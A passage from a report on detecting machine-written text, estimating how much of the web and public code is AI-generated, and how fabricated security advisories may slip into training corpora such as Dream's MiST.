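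*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the best closed general-purpose models match trained detectors at telling machine-written text from human text. Their false-positive rate is near zero, although it rises on newer text, and models with downloadable weights do worse. The paper's benchmark records separately who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose. This distinction is useful for security reports because a person can describe a chatbot's invented flaw in their own words, as Stenberg suspected some people had done at curl, and even a perfect detector of machine prose would pass such a report.

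### Likelihood methods

Binoculars needs no training on labelled examples. It relies on the tendency of language models to choose words that are also likely under other language models.

The calculation uses two existing models, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and goes through the text one token at a time. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, set out the two quantities involved. For a text of *L* tokens, they are:

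- Surprisal: *I* = −(1/*L*) Σᵢ ln *p*₂(*x*ᵢ)
- Cross-entropy: *H* = −(1/*L*) Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*₁(*v*) ln *p*₂(*v*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, *v* runs over every token possible at that position, and each model's probabilities are conditioned on the preceding text. Surprisal is the average error that pretraining reduces. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal under *p*₂ if the tokens had been sampled from *p*₁.

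The Binoculars score is *I*/*H*, a text's surprisal divided by the surprisal that two language models lead one to expect. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. Dividing by *H* adjusts for subjects on which text is hard to predict, whoever writes it. For example, a text with a surprisal of 1.8 and an expected surprisal of 2.4 scores 0.75, because its words are more predictable than expected. A human text on the same subject might have a surprisal of 2.4 and score 1.0.

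At the 1% cut-off, Binoculars caught 73% of the machine-written texts in RAID and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the English pages from before 2022. These results are about as good as Open Pangram's. But Binoculars caught only 34% of the essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, while Open Pangram caught 94%. It also runs at about a third of Open Pangram's speed.

Wang and colleagues found that Binoculars and similar detectors work well when a model continues a passage, but much less well when it follows an instruction. Instructions leave the text's surprisal about the same but lower the cross-entropy. In the example above, if *H* fell from 2.4 to 2.0 while *I* stayed at 1.8, the score would rise from 0.75 to 0.9, much closer to the human text's score. People who ask a chatbot for a vulnerability report are giving it an instruction, so this weakness matters for detecting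 slop. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how sharply a model's uncertainty rises and falls along the text, and say this signal is more reliable.

### Watermarks and metadata

Detectors that rely on style have to guess whether a model wrote a text, whereas a watermark is a signal that the developer deliberately adds as the model writes. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common scheme, in which software divides the vocabulary into two lists before each token and nudges the model towards one of them. Someone who knows how the lists were drawn up can check for the watermark by counting how many tokens came from the favoured list.

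If the lists of favoured and unfavoured tokens are the same size, text without a watermark takes about half its tokens from the favoured list. In a 200-token passage, 130 or more favoured tokens would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times, so a count of 130 is strong evidence of a watermark. In a 20-token passage, the same proportion is 13 tokens, and 13 or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Unlike the other methods, this one has a false-positive rate that anyone can calculate in advance.

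Watermark detection finds only text from models whose developers added the mark, and a person who runs a downloadable model can leave it out. Watermarks also suit prose better than patches and proofs of concept, because code often has only one correct next token. Ding and colleagues say that forcing a different choice can produce a wrong function name or a broken exploit. A weaker watermark would rarely change a token that the model considers nearly certain, so the code would carry little of the mark.

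Metadata can also reveal a machine author. Some coding assistants name themselves as co-author in the commit message, the note that accompanies a change to a program. This evidence is very reliable when present, since few people would falsely claim that an AI helped them. But it is easy to delete, and people seldom volunteer that they used AI, as curl found with its form.

Some platforms are considering whether to have researchers cryptographically sign their reports to prove who sent them. Ding and colleagues point out that a signed report can still describe a flaw that does not exist.

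### Technical prose, short texts and second-language writers

Of the kinds of text on which researchers have carefully tested detectors, mathematical papers are the closest to security writing. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took passages from papers posted before 2022 and had one of 15 models write a replacement for each, given the rest of the paper. They set every detector's cut-off to flag 0.1% of human passages. At that setting, on text extracted from PDFs, Open Pangram caught 25% of the ordinary prose written by leading models and none of the proofs. Binoculars caught about 0.1% of each.

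Pangram 4, using its own labels, caught 69% of the prose and 32% of the proofs. Adjusting its cut-off for this material raised those figures to 87% and 66%. Detectors that the team trained on mathematical papers caught 92% and 88%. Machine-written technical text is therefore detectable, but a detector may need training on that kind of text first. These studies include no comparable figures for vulnerability advisories, which have a narrower vocabulary and a more fixed layout.

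Huang and colleagues' detectors pick up style, which can be the same in a correct proof and a wrong one. The team also rejected the explanation that machine-written mathematics is easy to detect because it contains more mistakes.

Ding and colleagues predict a different failure on security text. They argue that detectors will flag too many human-written reports because these follow templates and quote standard program output, which makes them predictable. They do not measure this, but it is plausible for detectors that look only at how predictable the words are. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) provide some support in *Style as a Confound*. They ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, using those from before 2023 to measure false positives. Four detectors of this kind flagged more than 99% of the pre-2023 manuscripts.

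Binoculars flagged almost none of the same manuscripts, but it also caught little machine-written mathematics, so its low false-positive rate alone does not show that it can tell human text from machine text. Professional editing of the manuscripts affected the 13 detectors differently. One detector's false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% after editing, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%.

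Concern that detectors misjudge second-language writers goes back to a 2023 experiment described in *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. A later study of essays for a graduate admissions exam found no such bias, but its researchers had built their detectors specifically for that kind of essay. People all over the world publish security writing in English, and it is safest to treat the error rate on their texts as unknown until someone measures it.

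Length matters too. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive what happens when someone chooses a cut-off on long texts and applies it to short ones. A detector of the Binoculars type averages a measurement over all the tokens, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. If the cut-off gives a false-positive rate *α* at length *n*₀, the rate at length *n* is

1 − Φ(*z* √(*n*/*n*₀)),

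where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to *α*. A cut-off that gives 1% at the original length gives 5% at half the length and 12% at a quarter. This assumes that the average human score stays the same as texts get shorter, which held for Binoculars in their tests but not for simpler detectors, which lost sensitivity instead.

With a cut-off meant to wrongly flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 17% of those with 50 tokens and 29% of those with 10. Recalibrating the cut-off for each length brought the rate back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 22% of machine-written passages at 50 tokens and 59% at 200. Many CVE descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so a detector has very little text to judge. Open Pangram requires at least 50 words.

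### The best possible detector

Better training can reduce a detector's errors only up to a point, because some texts could have been written by either a person or a machine, and no one can tell which from the text alone.

To make this precise, let *P*_H(*x*) be the probability that a human writer produces the text *x* and *P*_A(*x*) the probability that an AI does. Suppose the detector knows both probabilities exactly and the two sources are equally common. Its best strategy is to choose whichever source makes the text more likely, and it is wrong whenever the less likely source actually wrote it. As Schnell shows, its average error is then half the overlap between the two distributions:

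best error = ½ Σₓ min(*P*_H(*x*), *P*_A(*x*)) = ½ (1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance, ½ Σₓ |*P*_H(*x*) − *P*_A(*x*)|. It is 0 if humans and machines produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. So a perfect detector is possible only if machines never write anything a person might write.

Suppose every advisory opens with one of three sentences. Human writers use them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model uses them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. For each sentence, the smaller of the two probabilities is 10%, 30% and 20%. These add up to 60%, so the best possible detector is wrong 30% of the time and the total variation distance is 0.4.

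Longer texts can be easier to classify. If each advisory contained two such sentences, chosen independently, the same calculation over the nine possible pairs would give a lowest possible error of 22%. If the second sentence always repeated the first, the error would stay at 30%. More text never makes the best detector worse, but it helps only if it adds new evidence. A long advisory made up mostly of required headings and standard phrases may be little easier to classify than a short one.

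The formula doesn't give the size of the overlap in practice, which varies with the subject, the writer, the model and the instructions. Ding and colleagues cite a correct theoretical result that detection becomes no better than chance as machine writing approaches human writing, but recent models have not reached that point. Detectors have caught more than 90% of machine-written mathematical prose with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, so the distributions are still far apart for that material.

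### What a filter leaves behind

Small error rates add up over a large collection. Suppose 240,000 of a million documents are machine-written, a share close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would remove 216,000 of the machine-written documents, but it would also discard 7,600 of the 760,000 human-written ones. Of the 776,400 documents left, 24,000, or 3.1%, would be machine-written.

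Now suppose the documents are technical prose and the false-positive rate is 10%. The detector still misses 24,000 machine-written documents, but it discards 76,000 human ones, ten times as many as before. Those human documents make up more than a quarter of everything it discards. The machine-written share of what remains hardly changes, at 3.4%, because it depends mostly on sensitivity.

Both examples assume a more sensitive detector than the free ones that researchers have tested. The remaining rows use measured rates.

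| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Machine texts left | Human texts discarded | Machine share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, general text | 90% | 1% | 24,000 | 7,600 | 3.1% |
| Assumed, technical prose | 90% | 10% | 24,000 | 76,000 | 3.4% |
| Open Pangram, web pages | 72% | 4.5% | 67,200 | 34,200 | 8.5% |
| Open Pangram and Binoculars both flag | 58% | 0.3% | 100,800 | 2,280 | 11.7% |
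| Open Pangram, mathematical prose | 25% | 0.1% | 180,000 | 760 | 19.2% |

Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging a text protects human texts well. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram and Binoculars make independent mistakes on human pages, so they rarely both flag the same one. But they tend to miss the same machine-written texts, and requiring agreement lets more machine-written text through than using either detector alone.

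How far to trust a single flag also depends on the proportion of machine-written text in the collection. Schnell gives the example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If half of the texts are machine-written, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are, then among 10,000 texts it flags 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. An archive of old vendor advisories probably resembles the second collection, so most of what a detector removed from it would be good material.

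Researchers can correct for known error rates when estimating the proportion of machine-written text in a large collection. But filtering requires a decision about each document, and no such correction can recover documents discarded by mistake.

### Checking whether the text is true

Fluent writing in an advisory is not evidence that the flaw exists. Abdullah and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote convincing entries for invented CVE numbers. There are several ways to check the claim itself, but they take more work than judging the writing.

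The easiest check is to look up the code that an advisory cites. If the advisory names a function in a particular version of an open-source program, a script can download that version and search for the function in seconds. This would have exposed two of the six SQLite advisories that JFrog tested, and checking line numbers would have exposed a third. The script has to use the exact version that the advisory names. A match proves very little, because a forger can attach an imaginary flaw to a real function. The method doesn't work for closed-source products or advisories that name no code.

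Ding and colleagues propose a measure called the Deductive Coverage Score. It breaks a claimed vulnerability into the conditions that must hold, for example that an attacker can control some input and that this input reaches a buffer too small for it. It then calculates the share of conditions for which the report gives concrete evidence, such as a code reference or an execution trace. A fabricated report can contain plenty of references, as the SQLite advisories did, so the score is meaningful only once someone has checked them. It would still help a reviewer to see which conditions have no support at all.

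Running the proof of concept, as JFrog did, is a much stronger test. It can take minutes for a small library or days for a product that needs special hardware. A successful run shows that something happens, but it may not be what the report claims, as with the false React exploits. A failed run is weaker evidence, because the flaw may depend on a setting or version that the tester got wrong.

When a report has no working proof of concept, automated tools can look for the flaw. Ding and colleagues review three kinds and find gaps in each. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can miss errors that depend on how memory is arranged. Fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, have trouble getting past checks for specific values. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs lead down each path through a program, but the number of paths grows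 too fast in large programs. Someone who knew these gaps could write a false report that none of the tools would disprove.

The most authoritative check is to ask the software's maintainers. They know which behaviour is intended and can tell an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. They can also recognise a flaw they have already fixed. Many projects repair security flaws without announcing them, so a model that has read the code changes can report one as new, and no database entry would show that it was already fixed. But maintainers have little time, they sometimes judge the same flaw differently, as Palo Alto Software and Kubernetes did over clickjacking, and a vendor may have reasons to play down a problem.

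| Method | Rough cost per item | What it can cover | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship detector | A fraction of a second | Any text of sufficient length | Discards accurate machine text, keeps false human text |
| Looking up cited code | Seconds, if automated | Claims about specific open-source code | Passes an invented flaw in a real function |
| Running the proof of concept | Minutes to days | Claims with usable exploit code | Rejects a real flaw after a faulty setup |
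| Asking the maintainer | Hours of expert time | Software that someone maintains | Follows the maintainer's view of what counts as a flaw |

Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram at about 30 texts per second, so it could score 10,000 advisories in under six minutes. Christopher Robinson estimates that maintainers spend two to eight hours on each report. At that rate, reviewing the same advisories would take 20,000 to 80,000 hours, or roughly 10 to 40 years of one person's work. It is more practical to run the fast checks first and have people review only what passes, roughly as curl does with proposed code changes.

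Much security writing still can't be tested by running a program, such as a blog post's general advice about passwords or a threat report that attributes an attack to a particular group. The suspect academic papers on ethical hacking were too vague to contradict. For text of this kind, an authorship detector may be the only practical filter, and its value depends on how well machine authorship predicts that a document is false or useless.

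Whether it helps to filter out machine-written text depends on how people are using models at the time. In the first filtering example, if one in ten machine-written documents is false, the detector removes 21,600 false documents along with 194,400 accurate ones. If nine in ten are false, those numbers swap. Either way, it removes only 1% of the errors that people made without a machine. Curl's bug reports moved a long way from the second case toward the first in the months before spring 2026, so a filter that made sense for them in 2025 could now be removing mostly good reports.

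## How much of the web and of public code is machine-written

Three studies from 2026 estimate how much of the web is machine-written. Their headline figures are 10%, 24% and 35%, and much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Estimates for public code differ even more.

### Three samples of the web

Visokay and colleagues sampled about 20,000 sites from each of 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026, and picked random pages from each site, 5.1 million in all. They ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when other high-scoring sites link to it, and included all of the roughly 900 top-ranked sites, most of which a purely random draw would have missed. They then weighted the results to match the make-up of the whole crawl. Only pages with at least 500 characters of main text counted, about 58% of everything Common Crawl saved.

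An estimated 23.6% of the pages studied contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Pew Research Center took a simple random sample of 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. It counted a page as showing signs of AI if the page scored at least 0.2 out of 1 on Open Pangram. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. Between 10% and 15% of the pages carry a publication date in their code, and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 showed signs of AI.

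*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from almost none before ChatGPT. For each of the 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, the researchers sampled pages that the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, had just saved for the first time, with no more than one page per site. They kept the longest paragraph of each page if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran it through Pangram v3, a commercial detector of AI-generated text.

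### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Because detectors make mistakes in both directions, the share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that machines wrote. If specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, then

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

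true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and flags 10% of pages. The true share is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 8.0%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 80 would be machine-written. The detector would catch 72 of those and wrongly flag about 28 of the 920 human-written pages, for a total of 100. If it flagged only 3% of pages, the corrected share would be zero, because it would flag 30 pages out of 1,000 even if people had written all of them.

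The correction can also raise the estimate. With the same error rates, a flagged share of 50% means a true share of 54%, because missed pages outnumber false flags. The flagged and true shares are equal at about 23%.

Estimates of small shares are very sensitive to the detector's assumed specificity. If the detector flags 10% of pages, the corrected estimate is 10.1% at a specificity of 0.99 and 5.9% at 0.95.

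Pew and Dolezal et al. report flagged shares without correcting for detector errors. Visokay et al. correct for them, using separate error rates for different languages, page lengths and kinds of site.

Pages from before 2022 can't show whether the detector's false-positive rate has changed since. If it flags more pages in 2026 than in 2024, that could mean there is more machine-written text or that the detector makes more mistakes on human text. Visokay and colleagues assume that error rates shifted once, at the start of 2022, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, their estimates for August 2026 range from 22.3% to 24.2% across 15 versions of the model. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift from crawl to crawl, and the estimate ranged from 9% to 22% depending on how much drift they allowed. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore understates the uncertainty.

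A second detector, Binoculars, was of little use on recent web pages, so the 24% figure depends mostly on Open Pangram. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the English pages that Open Pangram had flagged. Either many of Open Pangram's flags are wrong or Binoculars misses most current machine text. The second explanation seems more likely, since Binoculars does much worse when a model writes to instructions, as chatbots do.

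Pangram Labs built the main detector in all three studies and gave two of the teams free credits or a research grant, though it had no say in the results. If its detectors share a blind spot, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

Some evidence doesn't depend on a detector. Pew counted how often certain habits of chatbot prose appear in pages published since ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. Words that models favour, such as "delve" and "pivotal", rose from 12 to 26, although nearly all of that increase came by early 2024. People may also have picked up these habits from chatbots, so the counts are better evidence of the trend's direction than of its size.

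### Why the three figures differ

Pew's 10% and 35% come from the same crawl, but the 10% includes all the pages published before ChatGPT existed, which make up much of the web. Dated pages are probably not typical of the rest, because news articles and blog posts are more likely to carry a date than a page listing a shop's opening hours.

Pew and Dolezal and colleagues both report 35%, but their figures should differ because they cover different periods. Pew's figure is for July 2026 and averages over everything dated since late 2022, including pages from 2023, when few people published machine-written text. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for pages that were new in mid-2025. If both methods measured the same thing, Pew's figure for pages published in 2026 alone would presumably be well above 35%. Dolezal and colleagues also take one page from each site, so tiny sites count as much as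 huge ones, and small sites have more machine-written text.

The machine-written share of all pages can keep rising for years after the share of new pages levels off. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the company Graphite, which found that AI's share of newly published English articles levelled off at nearly half from early 2025 to early 2026. Suppose 24% of existing pages are machine-written, 48% of new ones are, and new pages replace a third of the crawl each year. A year later the overall share would be 32%. It would then climb more and more slowly towards 48%, without any further change in how people write.

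The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain, since both figures cover old and new pages. Restricting the comparison to English widens the gap, because Visokay and colleagues put the English-only share at 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure.

Part of the difference is that Pew included pages with very little text. If 58% of English pages pass Visokay and colleagues' length requirement and the others contain no machine-written text, then 32.8% of the pages that pass is 19% of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues similarly estimated that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of the pages in a sample like Pew's. They say this range includes Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it.

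The cut-off could account for the rest. Pew's cut-off wrongly flags fewer old pages than Visokay and colleagues' does, so it is probably stricter and misses more machine-written pages. By the formula above, a true share of 19% would produce 10% flagged if Pew's detector caught about half of the machine-written pages. That is plausible, because the same model caught only 72% of one benchmark at the looser setting. Pew does not report a sensitivity, and it left menus and footers in the text it tested, which may have made machine writing harder to detect. A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain machine-written or machine-edited text, depending heavily on whether nearly empty pages count.

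### Where machine-written pages are

The two studies that break their results down by type of site agree on the order, even though their levels differ.

| Pages | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pew, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On .com sites | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| On .org sites | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| On the roughly 900 most central sites | 11.6% | – |
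| On the least central 90% of sites | 27.5% | – |
| In English only | 32.8% | 10% (July) |
| With no English | 17.0% | – |
| With 300 words or more | 30.2% | – |
| With fewer than 150 words | 15.2% | – |

The most central sites include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The least central include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The two least central groups, which together make up 99% of sites and about 70% of pages, account for nearly four-fifths of the growth since December 2021. The pattern barely changed when Visokay and colleagues accounted for differences in language, length and type of site.

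A crawler that collects everything therefore gets most of its new machine-written text from sites that few others link to. Those sites are not necessarily bad. A roofer might have a chatbot write an accurate page about roof repairs, and all three studies also count model-edited human text as machine-written.

### Coding agents in public repositories

Public code is easier to study in one respect, because many coding agents leave traces in its metadata. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

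- a dedicated account under which the agent saves its changes, known as commits
- a standard phrase in the commit message, such as a co-author line
- the name of the tool, added to the developer's own name
- a configuration file that tells the tool how to behave in that project

They checked samples of the matches by hand. Matches on account names were always right, and the other methods were mostly right.

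Counts of machine-written code depend heavily on which traces researchers look for. In the October 2025 data, the dedicated account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had made 28,154 commits. Including commits identified by their messages raised the total thirtyfold, to 850,157. Many tools leave no trace in commits. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, had configuration files in 28,909 projects but no commits that the researchers could identify. GitHub Copilot had files in 92,276 projects but traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

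A researcher who looked only at commits or only at pull requests would badly misjudge which coding agents people use. The commit record has 850,157 commits by Claude Code and 843 by OpenAI's Codex, while a separate dataset has 5,137 pull requests by Claude Code and 814,522 by Codex. Claude Code usually commits directly. Codex usually submits its work as a pull request, and when a maintainer merges one, GitHub can combine the changes into a single commit that no longer names the agent.

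Khosravani and Mockus found 315,426 projects that had at least one commit with an AI trace between December 2025 and April 2026. Within those projects, traced commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December to 6.7% in March, excluding conventional bots. The share across all public code would be lower, because the calculation leaves out projects without any trace.

The true share is higher than the observed 6.7% because some AI-assisted commits leave no trace. Traces have a specificity close to 1, so the correction formula reduces to dividing the observed share by the sensitivity, which is the fraction of AI-assisted commits that leave a trace. The true share would be 13% if half of them do and 67% if one in ten does. Nobody knows the sensitivity, because there is no way to check whether code without a trace was AI-assisted, so 6.7% is only a lower bound for the projects it covers.

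Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, also relied on explicit traces to collect 302,579 commits by five AI tools. They examined 100 at random, and all 99 they could still find involved the tool in question. About 9% of the full set introduced at least one problem that automated checkers could detect, mostly poor style.

They first found 587,118 repositories with possible AI traces, then kept the 12,770 (about 2%) that had at least 100 stars. Selecting training code by popularity would therefore discard nearly all repositories with such traces. It would also discard most repositories without them, so it wouldn't necessarily lower the machine-written share of what is kept.

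### Code that carries no label

Finding unlabelled AI-written code requires a detector that works from the code itself. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined five existing text detectors into one. The researchers ran it on every file that changed in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories between January 2022 and mid-2025, and on more than 7,000 code changes that introduced or fixed flaws in the CVE catalogue.

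AI reportedly wrote 25% to 45% of files, depending on the programming language, and 39% of documentation files. These estimates are much less reliable than they look. On a test set with equal amounts of human and AI code, the detector used to produce them was right 71.8% of the time and caught 72.2% of the AI code, which implies that it also flagged about 29% of the human code. The table applies the correction formula with those error rates.

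| Files | Flagged as AI-written | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| Documentation | 38.6% | 23% |
| Core program logic | 34.5% | 13% |
| C | 27.3% | None |
| Java | 25.4% | None |
| Tests | 22.3% | None |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% | None |

The corrected figures aren't reliable either. The detector flagged only 9.7% of configuration and data files, which would be almost impossible if it wrongly flagged 29% of human files of that kind. Its error rate must vary a lot with the type of file, but Wang and colleagues measured it only on source code, leaving out documentation and configuration files. The human code in their test set dates from 2008 to 2010, before TypeScript existed, so the rate at which the detector mistakes human TypeScript for AI work is unknown.

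The trend over time is another reason to doubt the detector. It put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, and GitHub Copilot, which was available earlier, mainly completed lines and short functions. The tools of the time are very unlikely to have contributed that much. The detector may well be responding to the difference between modern code and code from 2008.

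The results for vulnerabilities have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues attribute more than three-quarters of the flaws in their sample to human code and the rest to AI. A detector with a false-positive rate of 29% could attribute as many flaws to AI even if people had written all the code. The share flagged was higher for some types of flaw, such as 51% for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in their output. The paper's results also contradict each other. In its comparison by language, AI introduces more flaws than it repairs, but in its timeline, AI mostly repairs more.

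Of these measurements, only the 39% for documentation covers technical prose. It is weak evidence that machine-written documentation was common in popular projects by 2025, and it could be much too high or much too low.

### What follows for security writing

None of these studies gives a separate figure for security writing, technical articles, or question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. Visokay and colleagues sorted pages by language, length and type of site but not by subject. Their 500-character minimum also excludes many short advisories and most comments and forum answers that have their own page.

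Much security writing is in English, and much of it consists of long articles on the .com sites of security firms and news outlets. Machine-written text is more common than average on English pages, in long articles and on .com sites. If security articles resemble other pages of the same kind, the general figures suggest that a third or more of them may contain some machine-written text. The share would be higher among recent articles and close to zero in the archives from before 2022, which hold much of what the field knows about older types of flaw.

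The low figure for government sites is less reassuring than it seems, because the fabricated SQLite records reached the NVD, a .gov site, even though no official wrote them. Similarly, GitHub is surely one of the web's most central sites, but anyone can post an advisory there, so readers can infer little about the text on a given page from the site's centrality.

As curl's reports show, the machine-written share is a poor estimate of slop. If a third of security articles were machine-written and one in ten of those were false or useless, slop would make up about 3% of all security articles. If nine in ten were, it would make up 30%. The studies of web pages do not narrow that range.

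The CVE catalogue allows a more direct estimate, though only of forgeries that people have caught. Even if all 55 advisories from the SQLite batch had become records, they would make up less than 0.1% of those published in 2026 by mid-September. SQLite has active developers, but a false record about an abandoned library could survive unnoticed for years.

Researchers could measure the rest by drawing 300 recent records about open-source software at random and testing each claim as JFrog did. If none were fabricated, they could say with 95% confidence that the true share of fabricated records was below 1%. Running the tests would take the most work, and some claims would remain unresolved because their records give too little detail.

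### Whether the web has become less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether web pages contain more factual errors as the share of machine-written text grows. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five factual claims from each page. They then recruited 50 people online to check the claims against established sources, such as news organisations, universities and governments, and mark each one as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. The researchers compared the share of refuted claims in each month with that month's share of machine-written text.

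Months with more machine-written text had slightly fewer errors, but the relationship was not statistically significant (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). In a separate survey, about three-quarters of American adults said they were running into more false information as AI content spread.

This is evidence against a large fall in accuracy across the web, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate one. Each checker assessed claims from five pages, so there were at most 250 pages across 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With at most 38 claims a month and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate would often fall anywhere from near zero to 20% by chance. With 33 data points, a correlation must also exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The test compared months rather than machine-written and human-written pages, so other changes in the web over that period could hide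 an effect.

The study found that machine-written pages resembled one another in meaning about 33% more than human pages did, and that pages overall were more similar in months with more machine-written text. This matters for training because a corpus can lose variety even if every page in it is accurate.

There is little reason to expect the accuracy result to carry over to security. The sample covered the general web, where someone who asks a chatbot for a page about a hair salon usually supplies the facts or knows them well enough to spot a mistake. People who ask a chatbot to find a vulnerability often can't judge the answer, and until recently bounties rewarded them for submitting it anyway. Errors could therefore be far more common in security text than on the web as a whole, but security pages are too small a part of the web to noticeably change its average error rate.

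The checking method would also work badly on security claims. A checker with a few minutes and a search engine can confirm the date of an election, but not that a function reads memory after freeing it. Checkers would mark many such claims "not enough evidence", which the study does not count as an error, and would mark some false ones as supported. For example, a checker who looked up one of the fabricated SQLite flaws in the days before MITRE rejected it would have found it in a US government database with a severity score, and could reasonably have accepted it.

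## How security text is selected for training

Developers discard much of the text they collect, so slop may never reach a training corpus. Their filters check whether a page is in the right language, on the right subject, readable and not a copy of another page, but few check whether its claims are true.

### How Dream built MiST

MiST is a pair of security models that the company Dream described in September 2026. Dream's researchers started with open-weight Qwen models and trained them on an extra collection of security text before fine-tuning, a step called mid-training. To build the collection, they began with a "seed corpus" of 219,661 documents (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, *MiST*, 2026).

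| Source | Documents | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records from the NVD | 156,834 | 23.9 |
| Wikipedia articles on security | 21,356 | 9.7 |
| Security reports, including blog posts | 3,506 | 8.6 |
| NIST publications | 16,827 | 7.7 |
| MITRE's reference catalogues | 2,182 | 7.0 |
| Guides to security platforms | 9,672 | 4.0 |
| MISP Galaxy, on attackers and malware | 8,104 | 2.4 |
| OWASP guidance on application security | 240 | 0.8 |
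| Code examples of common weaknesses | 940 | 0.6 |

CVE records make up 37% of the tokens. The researchers call the seed corpus "expert-vetted", but the vetting they describe consists mostly of choosing sources. The paper doesn't mention checking individual CVE records or excluding those marked as rejected in the catalogue.

The researchers did filter the blog posts. They collected 7,916 posts through RSS, a format websites use to announce new articles. Many were general commentary or not in English, so GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each post from 1 to 10 on how much of it was in English and on how closely it dealt with threat intelligence, meaning concrete information about attackers, malware, vulnerabilities and techniques. This cut the collection to 2,995 posts. The model was not instructed to judge accuracy, so an article that repeated a fabricated advisory in good English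 would probably have scored well on both.

A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters then paraphrased the seed documents, turned them into blog posts or textbook chapters, and wrote questions and answers about them. If a document contained a severity score or a weakness type, the researchers asked the model to explain and justify it. The model also wrote conversations for the fine-tuning stage. In all, 64.7 million tokens of seed text became about 1.29 billion tokens of training text, roughly 20 times as many.

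A false CVE record would be expanded in the same way as a real one. The average CVE record in the corpus has 152 tokens, roughly a paragraph, while the average textbook-style piece has 2,416. One paragraph about a nonexistent flaw could become several pages of confident explanation, including a justification for its severity score.

The same Qwen model then scored the rewritten samples on six qualities, including factuality, and the researchers dropped any sample with an overall score below 8 out of 10. This is a self-check, in which a model scores its own output or that of a closely related model. If the model compares a sample with the seed document, a faithful rewrite of a false record passes. If it relies on memory, it can't distinguish real flaws from invented ones published after its training. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have the same blind spots when scoring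 samples as when writing them.

Most corpora are also deduplicated to remove repeated text, but the MiST paper doesn't describe this step. The paraphrasing is meant to add repetition, because models learn a fact better from several wordings.

The most thorough filter in the project protects the tests that the researchers used to grade their models, because a model that has already seen the questions gets a misleadingly high score. The researchers removed CVE records that appear in two of the tests, along with code linked to a third, and logged what they removed. They then dropped every training sample that shared a run of 13 words with any test question or answer. Together these steps removed 3.78% of the candidate samples. These steps would catch a false advisory only if a test happened to quote it. However, the team could already find records by CVE number and delete them before training,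 so it would only have needed a different list of numbers to exclude rejected records.

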